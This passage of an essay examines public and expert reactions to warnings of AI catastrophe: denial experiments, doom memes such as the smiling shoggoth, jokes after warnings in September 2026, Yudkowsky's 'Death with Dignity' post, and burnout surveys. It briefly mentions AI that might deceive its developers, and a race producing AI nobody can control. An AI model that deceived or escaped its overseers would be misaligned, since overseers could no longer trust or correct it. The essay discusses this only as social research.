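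Another way to tell the two apart is to reduce people's need to defend themselves. In a self-affirmation exercise, people think or write about something they value, such as their family, which seems to make a threat easier to face. *How self-affirmation reduces defensive processing of threatening health information* (2009) tested the exercise on 84 coffee drinkers and non-drinkers before they read about the dangers of caffeine. Researchers could have AI skeptics do the same before they read a warning of catastrophe. Skeptics who are protecting themselves should become more receptive, while those who think the forecasts are poor should hardly change their opinion. Because the exercise might just make people agreeable, some participants should read a deliberately weak argument, which the exercise should not make more convincing.

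Campbell and Kay's method would show whether people are rejecting the danger or the remedy. One group would read a warning followed by a proposal for an international ban on advanced AI, and another would read the same warning followed by a proposal that AI companies buy insurance against disasters. If people who dislike regulation believe the warning more when it comes with the insurance proposal, their doubt is partly about the ban. Honest doubters may also infer the writer's politics from the remedy and trust the warning less, so both versions should name the same author.

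These experiments measure groups and can't show whether Gareth himself is in denial. To find out, someone could ask him in advance what would change his mind. If he says he would take warnings seriously from scientists with no stake in an AI company, he could then read some. An ordinary skeptic would either become less skeptical or find a specific fault in the scientists' arguments. If Gareth instead drops his claim that the warnings are a sales pitch and says that AGI is centuries away, and then, when shown evidence about that, says that nobody can predict anything, his disbelief probably didn't come from any of these reasons. The same procedure works for Ruth, who should be able to say what would convince her that a treaty could help.

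## Gallows humor, memes and ironic detachment

Gareth can at least say what would change his mind, but Lena, who forwarded the line about the Jets' playoff odds, hasn't made a claim that anyone could question. She may be frightened, think Hubinger is ridiculous, or just like football. People joked about AI doom long before September 2026, and many of the older jokes came from people who take the danger seriously.

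### p(doom) as small talk

The term p(doom) probably dates from a comment that the programmer Tim Tyler left in 2009 on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss reasoning and the risks of AI. Crouse (2025) writes in *AI p(doom) Debate Ranges From Superintelligence to Human Extinction* that people once considered it a dark joke. By 2023 it had become an icebreaker. That December, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose wrote that strangers at two tech events had casually asked him for his p(doom). The host of the podcast *Doom Debates* asks guests for theirs in a regular segment. In 2024, the Australian rock band King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard named its new record label p(doom) Records.

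People who give a p(doom) usually mean it. Yann LeCun has put his below 0.01%, which he considers less likely than an asteroid wiping out humanity, and Roman Yampolskiy has put his at 99.9% or higher. The humor comes from asking about everyone's death as casually as people ask about someone's job. Critics point out that people often give these figures without specifying what counts as doom, by when, or whether they assume that anyone will build AGI. Some suggest treating a p(doom) as a sign that the speaker belongs to a group that has thought hard about AI, in which case a person who quotes one at a party may be neither joking nor afraid.

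Most people outside the field first heard the odds of AI catastrophe without the small talk that surrounds them among researchers. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Coxon's resignation post drew more than 110 million views, and that outsiders heard the odds as a safety alarm, whereas researchers may say 10% to mean that they are very uncertain. The article compares the situation to Boeing's head of safety announcing, just before takeoff, that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

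### The shoggoth

The best-known AI doom meme shows a shoggoth, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's novella *At the Mountains of Madness* (1936), with a smiley face. In the novella, an ancient race creates the huge, shapeless shoggoths as slaves, and they bring about its collapse. According to the website Know Your Meme, the user @TetraspaceWest posted the first drawing of AI as a shoggoth on Twitter on 30 December 2022, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

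The drawing, made in Microsoft Paint, shows two nearly identical creatures covered in eyes. One is labeled "GPT-3", after the OpenAI language model. The other is labeled "GPT-3 + RLHF" and wears a small smiling mask. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a stage of training that uses people's judgments of a model's answers to steer it toward polite and helpful ones. The drawing implies that this training changes the model's manner but not the strange thing underneath.

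Goujon and Ricci's *Shoggoth with Smiley Face* traced the comparison through 1,271 posts on X, formerly Twitter, from 2014 to early 2024. The comparison was at first about appearance. In June 2015 a Reddit user saw a slimy, many-eyed picture made with Google's image software and asked whether the computer had "created Shoggoth". The monster came to stand for the model itself only with the 2022 drawing. Posts multiplied from February 2023. Elon Musk shared a version that month and deleted it after it had collected roughly 72,000 likes, according to Lambert, who teaches a course on RLHF. The New York Times ran an article on the meme in May 2023, and *Meme in AI*, on the American Dialect Society's mailing list, explained it to linguists.

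Goujon and Ricci found that people used the meme in two ways. Some used it to show that they belonged, since outsiders would struggle to understand two monsters labeled with technical acronyms. Fans put the creature on mugs, stickers and soft toys. Others used it to teach people about language models. In a more elaborate drawing from February 2023, a vast mouth stands for the first stage of training, on huge amounts of internet text; a pinkish human face stands for the next stage; and the smiley stands for RLHF. Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, used this picture to explain language models in a thread with nearly 700,000 views.

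Someone who uses the shoggoth to explain training is engaging with the subject. But Goujon and Ricci think that the publicity helped to tame the image, and a monster sold as a soft toy may be less alarming. They studied how the meme spread and how people used it, but not whether it made those who saw it more or less afraid of AI.

### Robot overlords

The joke about welcoming our robot overlords, in which the speaker surrenders before anyone has asked him to, comes from television. In a 1994 episode of *The Simpsons*, a newsreader wrongly concludes that giant ants are about to conquer the Earth and immediately welcomes "our new insect overlords". In February 2011 Ken Jennings, who was losing the quiz show *Jeopardy!* to IBM's computer Watson, wrote beneath his final answer that he welcomed the new computer overlords.

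The joke about welcoming robot overlords literally expresses resignation, but people also use it to say that they see no danger. When the newsletter Impact AI asked readers for their p(doom), the answer for anyone below 10% was "Bring on the robot overlords, I'm ready", and the answer for anyone above 50% was "Time to panic and/or become a prepper". Serious skeptics and people who find the whole subject silly had to choose the same joke, and readers could not answer that the risk was high and the government should act. Under the poll, the newsletter joked that AI safety researchers can't say how many of them it takes to change a lightbulb because the answer is an information hazard. The joke relies on readers knowing that some of these researchers worry about publishing dangerous knowledge.

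### Jokes after the September warnings

Within days of the warnings by Coxon and Hubinger, comedians, columnists and ordinary users of X were joking about them. One useful way to sort the jokes is by whether they would still be funny to someone certain that AI could never kill anyone.

In his monologue of 17 September, Jimmy Kimmel responded to President Trump's dismissal of the idea that AI would take over the world. Kimmel said that presidents in films about robot takeovers always say this at the beginning, according to TheWrap's *Jimmy Kimmel Knows How to Convince Trump AI Is Dangerous*. He also joked that the Amish had no idea what was happening and would be the only people left. Both jokes assume the threat is real and get their humor from people who deny it or haven't heard of it.

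Trump wrote on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. The Poke's *Donald Trump said that the only control needed over AI* (2026) collected 23 replies. An account in the name of Larry the Downing Street cat asked whether Trump knew one, and the British politician Ed Davey suggested the United States get one. These replies also assume that AI needs controlling, though many of the people who wrote them would have mocked Trump on any subject.

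The humor in Wonkette's *AI Is Going To Kill Us All, Say People Trying To Sell* (2026) depends on readers thinking the danger is invented. The article describes the warnings as problems that people in the industry "made up in their own heads", calls Coxon's resignation a breakdown, and compares AI executives to schoolgirls copying each other's hairstyles. It also gives reasons for its skepticism, such as Sam Altman's background in sales and investment, so it isn't evidence of motivated disbelief. Gizmodo (2026) is less dismissive. It calls Coxon an "AI doomlord" and recommends reading his post by a campfire with a flashlight under one's chin, but it also explains his point that a race between companies could produce an AI that nobody can control.

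Other jokes work whatever the reader believes about the danger. In The Babylon Bee's satirical news story *Anthropic Boasts They Will Kill Off Humanity Way Before OpenAI* (14 September 2026), the company presents benchmarks showing that its models would cause extinction in half the computing time OpenAI needs, and do so very politely. Readers who fear AI can laugh at a company that builds what it warns against, while others can laugh at the marketing. The same goes for the argument, in a post on X quoted in Garbage Day's *AI is still boring and also bad and also expensive*, that Americans must build the AI that murders them before China does, because it would be ridiculous to die at the hands of a computer that speaks Chinese.

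On 26 September, *Saturday Night Live* had Jane Wickline play Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Her Amodei begs the public to stop the AI he is building, until an evil inner voice modeled on Gollum from *The Lord of the Rings* tells him to lie. In *SNL Roasts Anthropic's Dario Amodei As Stuttering, Double Talking Doom Hustler*, Strange (2026) takes the sketch as a sign that the public no longer believes the "AI doom marketing" of Anthropic and OpenAI. The Quinnipiac poll taken that same weekend suggests otherwise, since most Americans were concerned about human survival, though most also distrusted the leaders of AI companies. People who hold both views could have enjoyed the sketch without thinking the danger was invented.

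VICE's *Rated and Slated* contains a clear example of ironic detachment, a tone that commits the speaker to nothing. Its columnist claims to have bet his house, his dog and his record collection on AI wiping everyone out, so that he won't be disappointed either way, though nobody could collect on that bet. The column doesn't make clear whether he thinks 10% is too high, too low or about right, and he could deny holding any of these views. Yudkowsky left himself a similar way out when he published "Death with Dignity" on April Fool's Day.

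These examples can't show how many people respond to doom messages by joking. Kimmel and *Saturday Night Live* are paid to be funny, and The Poke picks out the best jokes. A count of posts would also miss people who joke about AI only with their friends.

### Three theories of why people joke and what follows

In *"Gallows Humor": A Sociological Phenomenon* (1942), the sociologist Antonin Obrdlik described gallows humor among Czechs under German occupation. He argued that jokes about the occupiers strengthened people's morale and will to resist, and unsettled the occupiers. He therefore treated the jokes as a measure of morale, and thought that an oppressed people that stopped joking had either become indifferent or lost the will to resist.

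Obrdlik relied on observation and didn't measure morale separately, so he couldn't show whether joking made people braver or brave people joked more. Unlike Lena, who risks nothing by forwarding a line about the Jets, the Czechs he observed had an enemy to laugh at and could be arrested for a joke about Hitler, so telling one was a small act of resistance. The replies to Trump and the *Saturday Night Live* sketch fit Obrdlik's account better because they target powerful people, whereas the VICE bet has no opponent. Jokes by AI researchers fit even less well, because some of the researchers are helping to build what they joke about.

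In *Benign Violations* (2010), Peter McGraw and Caleb Warren argue that people laugh when something seems wrong or threatening and, at the same time, seems all right. A threat can seem all right because some other rule excuses it, because the person doesn't care much about the rule it breaks, or because it feels far away. In one experiment, people read about a church that raffled off an SUV to attract members. People who didn't go to church were more likely to be amused than churchgoers, who cared more about how a church should behave.

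On this theory, the burning-world jokes should amuse people who find AI somewhat threatening, but not those who are terrified of it or see no threat in it. In *The Rise and Fall of Humor* (2014), McGraw, Lawrence Williams and Warren found a similar pattern over time in reactions to jokes about Hurricane Sandy, which hit the eastern United States in 2012. Amusement rose, peaked and then fell over about 100 days, presumably because the disaster was at first too painful to laugh at and later too remote to seem wrong. Extinction by AI has not happened, which may give a columnist enough distance to joke about it the same week he hears the odds.

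For *All Joking Aside* (2007), Robin Nabi and colleagues gave people comedians' material on social issues. People who found a message funny paid closer attention to it, liked the comedian more and argued less with what he said. Each of these should make a message more persuasive, but people also discounted it as just a joke, so it was no more persuasive at first than a serious message. The study found some sign of a delayed effect, as if people later remembered the point and forgot that it came from a comedian. Discounting a claim as a joke resembles disbelief, but the person hasn't judged the claim false and may never have judged it at all.

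### What experiments with funny messages found

Goujon and Ricci's study of the shoggoth is among the few scholarly works on an AI doom meme. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested how such memes affect people's attitudes to AI, so any claim about their effect rests on research into other threats.

The closest case is the COVID-19 pandemic. *Consuming Memes During the COVID Pandemic* (Myrick, Nabi and Eng, 2021) describes an experiment from December 2020 in which 748 people saw either three memes or plain text without the pictures. People who saw memes were more amused and felt more positive emotion, which was associated with less stress about the pandemic. Memes with captions about COVID-19 made people think more deeply about the content than other memes did, and people who thought more deeply felt better able to cope. So a joke about a threat can calm people while keeping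 them thinking about it.

The link to stress is indirect, however. Random assignment shows that the memes caused the amusement, but the amused people may have been less stressed for other reasons. The researchers measured feelings and confidence, and did not record whether anyone then wore a mask or avoided crowds. People can't individually protect themselves from an AI catastrophe, so feeling able to cope might mean only that they had got used to the idea of extinction, which would be fear control.

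Climate messages are a closer comparison for AI because the remedy is political. Christofer Skurka and colleagues, in *Pathways of Influence in Emotional Appeals* (2018), showed young adults short videos about climate change, one meant to frighten and another meant to amuse. The frightening video made people see climate change as riskier. Both raised their intention to take part in climate activism, but the funny one did so mainly among the youngest viewers, aged 18 to 24. This is evidence against the idea that joking about a threat always makes people passive. It is weak evidence that memes about AI would lead to action, though, because stating an intention takes little effort, and climate activism is far more familiar to young people than activism on AI. The videos, like the hopeful messages in Hornsey and Fielding's experiment, were also designed by professionals to persuade, while the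 Jets joke was not designed to win support for a treaty.

### One meme under each theory

The Poke wrote that Trump's post brought to mind the cartoon dog in the flames, from a 2013 webcomic by KC Green in which the dog sits at a table in a burning room and says, "This is fine." If Lena posts the picture the day after Hubinger's warning, the theories lead to different expectations about her and her friends. Only Obrdlik's deals much with action, though, and some of the entries below extend what the researchers argued.

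| Theory | Fear | Belief in the danger | Willingness to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obrdlik | Easier to bear, because Lena shares it with friends | She accepts that the danger is real | Kept up or raised, if the joke has an opponent |
| McGraw and Warren | Moderate: she is alarmed but feels safe enough to laugh | She thinks the danger is real but remote or uncertain | No direct prediction, though a remote danger gives her less reason to hurry |
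| Nabi and colleagues | No prediction | Her friends pay attention but discount the message, so their beliefs hardly change at first | Little change at first, perhaps some later |

How well Obrdlik's account fits the meme depends on whom the dog represents. If Lena captions it "Anthropic" or "the White House", she is mocking people who could put the fire out, and friends who laugh may find that they share her opinion of those people. If she captions it "me reading the news", the joke is about her own failure to act, and Obrdlik's theory explains little about that version. She might post it because she is ashamed and about to do something, or because laughing at herself makes it easier to do nothing.

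McGraw and Warren's theory is easy to test. It implies that if an AI agent caused many deaths next month, Lena would stop posting the dog meme, because the danger would no longer feel remote. She would also lose any wish to post it if she came to believe that AI was harmless. If someone shared the meme as often after a disaster as before, that would be evidence against the theory, unless the disaster meant nothing to them.

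Researchers could test the dog's effect on its audience by adding a group to the experiment on doom messages and treaties described earlier. This group would see the dog after reading the doom message, and researchers would compare the letters it sent to representatives with those sent by the group that read only the message. If Nabi is right, the dog may make people take the message less seriously. If the calm that Myrick's team found carries over, people might be less frightened and send just as many letters, or be comfortable enough to send fewer.

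This would still not show how joking affects Lena, because she chose the picture and her friends only saw it. To find out, researchers would need to have a random half of the people who had read the message write a caption for the dog and the other half write a plain sentence about the news, then offer everyone the same letter to sign.

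## "Death with dignity" and its reception among AI safety researchers

In a LessWrong post on 1 April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky announced that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded in 2000, had a new strategy called "Death with Dignity". He was writing for people already trying to prevent an AI catastrophe, and he told them that humanity would not solve the alignment problem or even try very hard, and so could not survive. He suggested that they instead help humanity die with slightly more dignity. He meant this to keep them working, although it sounds like an invitation to give up.

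Yudkowsky was pessimistic about most of the remedies his readers had in mind. If researchers at an AI company found a sign that their system might be planning to deceive them, he expected the managers to ask what they could do about it, hear that nobody knew, and go ahead because rivals were close behind. He didn't think persuading companies to back off would help much either. If DeepMind and Anthropic both did so, he wrote, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

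### Measuring effort in bits

Yudkowsky saw that such odds could make people stop trying, because "doubling our chances of survival will only take them from 0% to 0%". The zeros are rounded. A researcher whose life's work moves the chance from 0.1% to 0.2% has doubled it, but it still looks like nothing. He therefore proposed that people judge their work by what it does to the odds, meaning the chance that humanity survives divided by the chance that it doesn't. He defined dignity as the logarithm of these odds. If p is the chance of survival and the logarithm is to base 2, the unit is the bit:

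dignity = log₂(p / (1 − p))

Doubling the odds always adds one bit. Going from 0.1% to 0.2% takes the odds from 1:999 to 2:998, a gain of 1.001 bits. Going from 50% to 67% takes them from 1:1 to about 2:1, a gain of 1.02 bits.

| Chance of survival | Odds | Chance after one more bit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1:999 | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 10% | 1:9 | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 1:1 | 66.7% | 16.7 |
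| 90% | 9:1 | 94.7% | 4.7 |

When the chance of survival is 0.1%, gaining one bit raises it very little, but ten bits would raise it to 50.6%. Yudkowsky granted that enough dignity would mean survival, but he told readers not to get their hopes up because he expected bad news to cancel the gains.

One reader explained Yudkowsky's reasoning as a choice among three ways to avoid paralysis. People can try to change their own psychology, which rarely works. They can persuade themselves that something will probably save humanity, but a false belief spreads into their other beliefs and leads to bad decisions. Or they can change their goal from survival, which they will probably not achieve, to raising the odds of survival, which they can do this week. Yudkowsky chose the third because he thought it did the least damage to people's judgment.

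If no effort changes the odds, as Ruth believes, nobody can earn bits. Yudkowsky was far gloomier about the outcome than she is, but he thought work could still raise the chance of survival, so he was an extreme pessimist and not quite a fatalist. The survey test that separates Ruth from Omar could easily miss this difference. If an effort raised the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2%, Yudkowsky would give catastrophe a 99.9% chance without the effort and 99.8% with it. A researcher who rounded to whole numbers would count him as a fatalist. Asking about odds works better with people this pessimistic.

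A commenter pointed out that maximizing average log odds can mean choosing a plan with a lower average chance of survival. Suppose plan A is equally likely to leave humanity with a 0.1% or a 1% chance of survival, and plan B leaves it with 0.5% for certain. Plan A has the higher average chance, 0.55%, but its log odds average −8.3 bits against −7.6 for plan B, so anyone maximizing dignity would choose B.

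Yudkowsky answered with the example of a gambler who expects to make many more bets. A bet with a 51% chance of doubling his money and a 49% chance of bankrupting him is favorable on average, but after ten of them he has only about a 0.1% chance of having any money left. He does better by growing his money steadily. In the same way, Yudkowsky wanted people with very poor odds to collect bits for now, though the real long-run goal was still the probability of survival.

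The change of goal did not keep Yudkowsky working at full strength. He wrote that he had fought hardest when survival seemed about 50% likely, had burned himself out to some degree, and was now taking some time partly off and "trying a little less hard". This fits the table, in which a bit adds 16.7 points of survival at 50% and 0.1 points at 0.1%. If bits had fully replaced survival as his goal, the worse odds would have given him no reason to ease off. He mentioned his burnout, but he also showed a mild form of resignation when he wrote that he could be kind to himself if the world was ending and he couldn't stop it.

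### Desperate schemes

Despair can also make people reckless. Someone who thinks everyone will die anyway may feel free to assume that an unlikely plan will work, because they lose nothing if it doesn't. Yudkowsky objected that people rarely stop at one such assumption. Someone who makes five independent assumptions, each with a one in five chance of being true, is planning for a world with a 1 in 3,125 chance of being real. He thought that if humanity did survive, it would be because some people had kept an accurate view of their situation and were ready to use unexpected luck.

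He rejected lying and other unethical shortcuts for similar reasons. He argued that such schemes almost never work, and that people who lie to gain resources lose the trust they would need if real hope appeared. He also advised against running through the streets wailing about doom, because that would link belief in the danger with people who can't control themselves. But he defended talking openly about the odds, even if some people panicked.

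Some readers proposed desperate schemes despite Yudkowsky's explicit warning. One asked about last-ditch plans that others had discarded as too risky, and suggested that a researcher might get more done if a colleague controlled an electrode in the pleasure center of the researcher's brain. Another could imagine a world war being a great thing, because each side would destroy the other's data centers. Yudkowsky asked the first reader whether the plan was to do the bad thing and then almost certainly have everybody die anyway. These readers may have been provoking him, or they may have held such views for years, so their comments are poor evidence that his pessimism made anyone reckless.

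### Which parts were a joke

The date and the title confused many readers. In a clarification that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares endorsed, a colleague at MIRI wrote that two parts of the post were jokes. One was the title, because neither a high p(doom) nor a way of thinking about it is really a strategy. The other was the closing exchange, in which an imaginary reader asks whether the post is an April Fool's joke and Yudkowsky replies, "Why, of course!" The near-hopeless estimate and the advice about dignity were serious, though the colleague treated "0%" as a figure of speech. The colleague also wrote that MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk.

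The closing joke is gallows humor, but Yudkowsky also meant it as an easy way out for readers who might react badly. He tells the imaginary reader that many serious people think AGI is thirty years away, and that anyone convinced by this will be happier and less disruptive if they keep believing it. Most campaigners try to overcome denial, but Yudkowsky seems to have preferred that these readers stay in denial rather than panic.

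The clarification also showed that others at MIRI were less gloomy. In a survey about a year earlier, five of its researchers had put the chance of catastrophe at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. For someone at 70%, one bit would raise the chance of survival from 30% to 46%, so they would have little need for a special unit to see that the work is worthwhile. With only five answers, the survey may not represent MIRI as a whole.

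### Readers who lost heart and readers who took heart

*Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply on the same forum, accepts Yudkowsky's strategy but not its name. Its writer finds "dying with dignity" depressing because it suggests a terminally ill patient who has accepted death. The alternative, "playing to your outs", comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering, in which an out is a card that could still win a nearly lost game. Suppose a player has 40 cards left in her deck and will lose unless she draws one of two particular cards next. She should make whatever move wins if she draws one of them, even though she knows the chance is only one in 20.

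The writer also mentions a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered because Yudkowsky kept saying that everyone's plans would fail. This is the most direct testimony here that doom messages discourage the people doing the work, but it is secondhand and concerns one unnamed person, and the writer was unsure how large the effect was. Predictions of doom may not have been the cause, since researchers who keep hearing that their ideas are worthless may lose heart even if they are optimistic about AI.

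Several commenters thought that "play to your outs" could encourage the schemes Yudkowsky had warned against. Nobody can list the ways to survive AI as a card player can count her outs. Someone who mistakes a bad plan for an out may ruin chances he never noticed, and it is much easier to invent a plan that does great harm than one that solves the problem. The writer replied that the bigger danger seemed to be that too few people were trying to make good plans at all. A defender of Yudkowsky's wording argued that people can often tell which of two plans is more dignified even when they can't tell which is less likely to end in death.

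The original post drew more than 500 comments, and some readers described distress. One had been in tears, and another could not face the facts without feeling terrible and was going drinking. One commenter called the goal of dignity "tantamount to giving up", whatever the odds, and doubted that anyone would fight as hard for it as for a wonderful future.

Other readers found the post steadying. One compared it to falling out of an illusion and noticing the ground underfoot. At least three said that it had pushed them toward working on alignment themselves or reorganizing their lives. One of these, who lived in Europe and knew of no alignment organizations there, planned to spend four days finding out whether progress was possible, but expected the work to remain a hobby. In line with the distinction between pessimism and fatalism, another reader felt more motivated by the thought of dying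 soon, but would "probably go into art or something" if the probability of success were literally zero.

These comments don't show what readers did next or how common each reaction was. Suppose that 10,000 people read the post, 300 of them quietly gave up on AI safety, and 30 felt newly determined. If three of the determined readers commented and none of those who gave up did, the post would appear to have inspired people and discouraged no one. The readers had also come to LessWrong already interested in the danger, and there was no comparison group of similar people who had not read the post.

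Yudkowsky's colleague suggested that people try several attitudes and keep whichever works for them, since minds differ. Researchers could test this by giving three groups of AI safety workers the same estimate of the odds. They would advise one group to die with dignity, advise another to play to their outs, and give the third no advice, then record how much work each group did over the next month.

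### Calm and anger

A later essayist went further than Yudkowsky and argued that people can be at peace with doom without changing their goal. He found he could think about doom calmly if he stopped wishing it away and grasping at hope, and he still meant to do all he could to prevent it. He pointed out that many people enjoy computer games they are certain to lose, though he acknowledged that those games let players see their progress. He credited meditation for his calm, but warned that the calm might be a fluke because he was describing how he felt that day.

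He also described a strategy game in which he ran out of everything except boxes of dirt, kept throwing them at his opponent, and won. The story is an argument for persistence, but he was wrong to think he had lost, so it offers less encouragement to someone who is right to think so.

One reader, a researcher and parent, agreed that calm can be healthy but thought anger would often be more useful. This reader was motivated by anger at people who impose the risk on everyone else, and thought it could also unite others and make dangerous AI research shameful enough to slow it. The reader added that listeners may doubt someone who describes the end of the world without passion, but admitted that outrage distorts judgment and can provoke violence. The essayist replied that he trusts angry arguments less, and that furious crowds who could not explain the danger would make the case look bad.

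Becoming calm is fear control, but Leventhal thought people could manage their fear and the danger at the same time, and the essayist claims to do both. Neither writer offered evidence beyond experience and argument. They disagree partly because they have different tasks in mind, since someone who debugs code all day may need calm, while someone organizing a protest needs a crowd that cares.

### MIRI after the post

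MIRI kept working but changed its priorities. Its leaders had already concluded in 2020 that the research program they began three years earlier had largely failed. In early 2024 the new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. MIRI's main goal would now be an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than people. One staff member dissented, arguing that MIRI could still contribute most through research.

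Bourgon explained that MIRI had become even less hopeful about finding a technical solution in time, while the public had proved more receptive than expected. Yudkowsky's 2023 article in TIME was the magazine's most visited page for a week. At a US Senate forum, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking the participants for their p(doom). Bourgon still thought such policy efforts were very unlikely to save humanity, but he knew of no plan more likely to succeed.

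In 2022 Yudkowsky predicted that nobody would listen, in the end, to the people who understood the danger. If MIRI had treated that as settled, it would not have found out how many people were willing to listen. His prediction may still prove right about whether governments will act.

MIRI's history shows that people who expect catastrophe can keep working for years. Soares was still making the case to an audience at Harvard in March 2026. But MIRI's history doesn't show that pessimism has no effect on effort, because anyone there who lost heart could leave, and those who stayed had salaries and colleagues to keep them going. MIRI also moved its effort toward the remedy that had begun to look more hopeful, as Witte's model would predict. A drop in its hours of alignment research might therefore look like resignation even if its total work on the danger hadn't fallen. A lone researcher who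 despaired of a technical solution might have had no other work to move to.

### Burnout among AI safety workers

Surveys have begun to measure how people in the field are coping. Spencer Greenberg, founder of the website Clearer Thinking, surveyed people working on AI, other existential risks, animal welfare and similar causes, and discussed the survey with the career advice organization 80,000 Hours. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. The table shows the share who reported each problem.

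| Problem | Share |
|---|---|
| Trouble leaving work behind at the end of the day | 68% |
| Feeling like a fraud despite being competent | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Worry or anxiety | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Fear of death | 22% |

The most common problem affects people who work too much, whereas resignation would make it easier to stop working in the evening. Hopelessness, the problem closest to fatalism, is among the least common, and the survey combined it with depression. Still, 52% said their problems hurt their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Greenberg argued in a June 2026 interview with Rodriguez that people who exhaust themselves defeat their own purpose. Yudkowsky's burnout is an example, since he deliberately worked at the expense of his future effort and could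 later do less.

These percentages are rough, since with about 80 answers, chance alone could move the 29% by ten points in either direction. People with psychological problems may also have been more likely to answer a survey about them, while people who had already left the field in despair probably did not receive it. The survey also included people who work on animal welfare, who may feel hopeless for reasons unrelated to AI.

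Fear of doom may not be the main cause of the distress, because young academics report similar problems. In a pooled analysis of PhD students, 24% had clinically significant symptoms of depression, and in a *Nature* survey of postdoctoral researchers, 51% had considered leaving science because of mental health concerns related to their work. The questions differ too much for a close comparison. But many people in AI safety also live on short fellowships and compete for few permanent jobs, which could wear them down even if they thought humanity would survive.

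A survey of 37 people in Australia and New Zealand who worked in AI safety, or hoped to, supports the same conclusion. On a scale from 0 to 5, they rated a lack of well-paid local jobs (3.1) and a lack of mentors (3.0) as the biggest obstacles to their progress. Of the 36 who answered a question about loneliness, 26 felt lonely or disconnected at least sometimes. The list of 15 obstacles did not include a belief that catastrophe is unavoidable. However, the organizer had drawn the list from 35 interviews about careers, and people who had lost hope might not have volunteered for an interview or thought to mention it.

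Other evidence is more limited. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* describes a fair amount of burnout at Constellation, a workplace shared by people from many AI safety organizations, but this is one resident's impression of a summer there. Rethink Wellbeing, which runs mental health programs for effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers), has invited them to take a survey on mental health and productivity and has promised to publish the results.

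None of these surveys seems to have compared people's p(doom) with how much they work. Training programs could do this, because they know who enters the field and can trace people who leave. MATS, one of the largest programs for AI safety researchers, reports that about 80% of its alumni are still in the field, but that figure doesn't show why the others left. A program could ask all its entrants how likely they think survival is with and without a serious effort, then contact them all again two years later.

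If the people who left had seen less difference between the two answers than equally successful people who stayed, fatalism would be a likely reason for leaving. If they had been more pessimistic but seen as much difference, pessimism itself might be wearing people out. If most of them had left when their fellowships ended without a job offer, the program should worry less about members' p(doom) and more about what happens to them after the fellowship.
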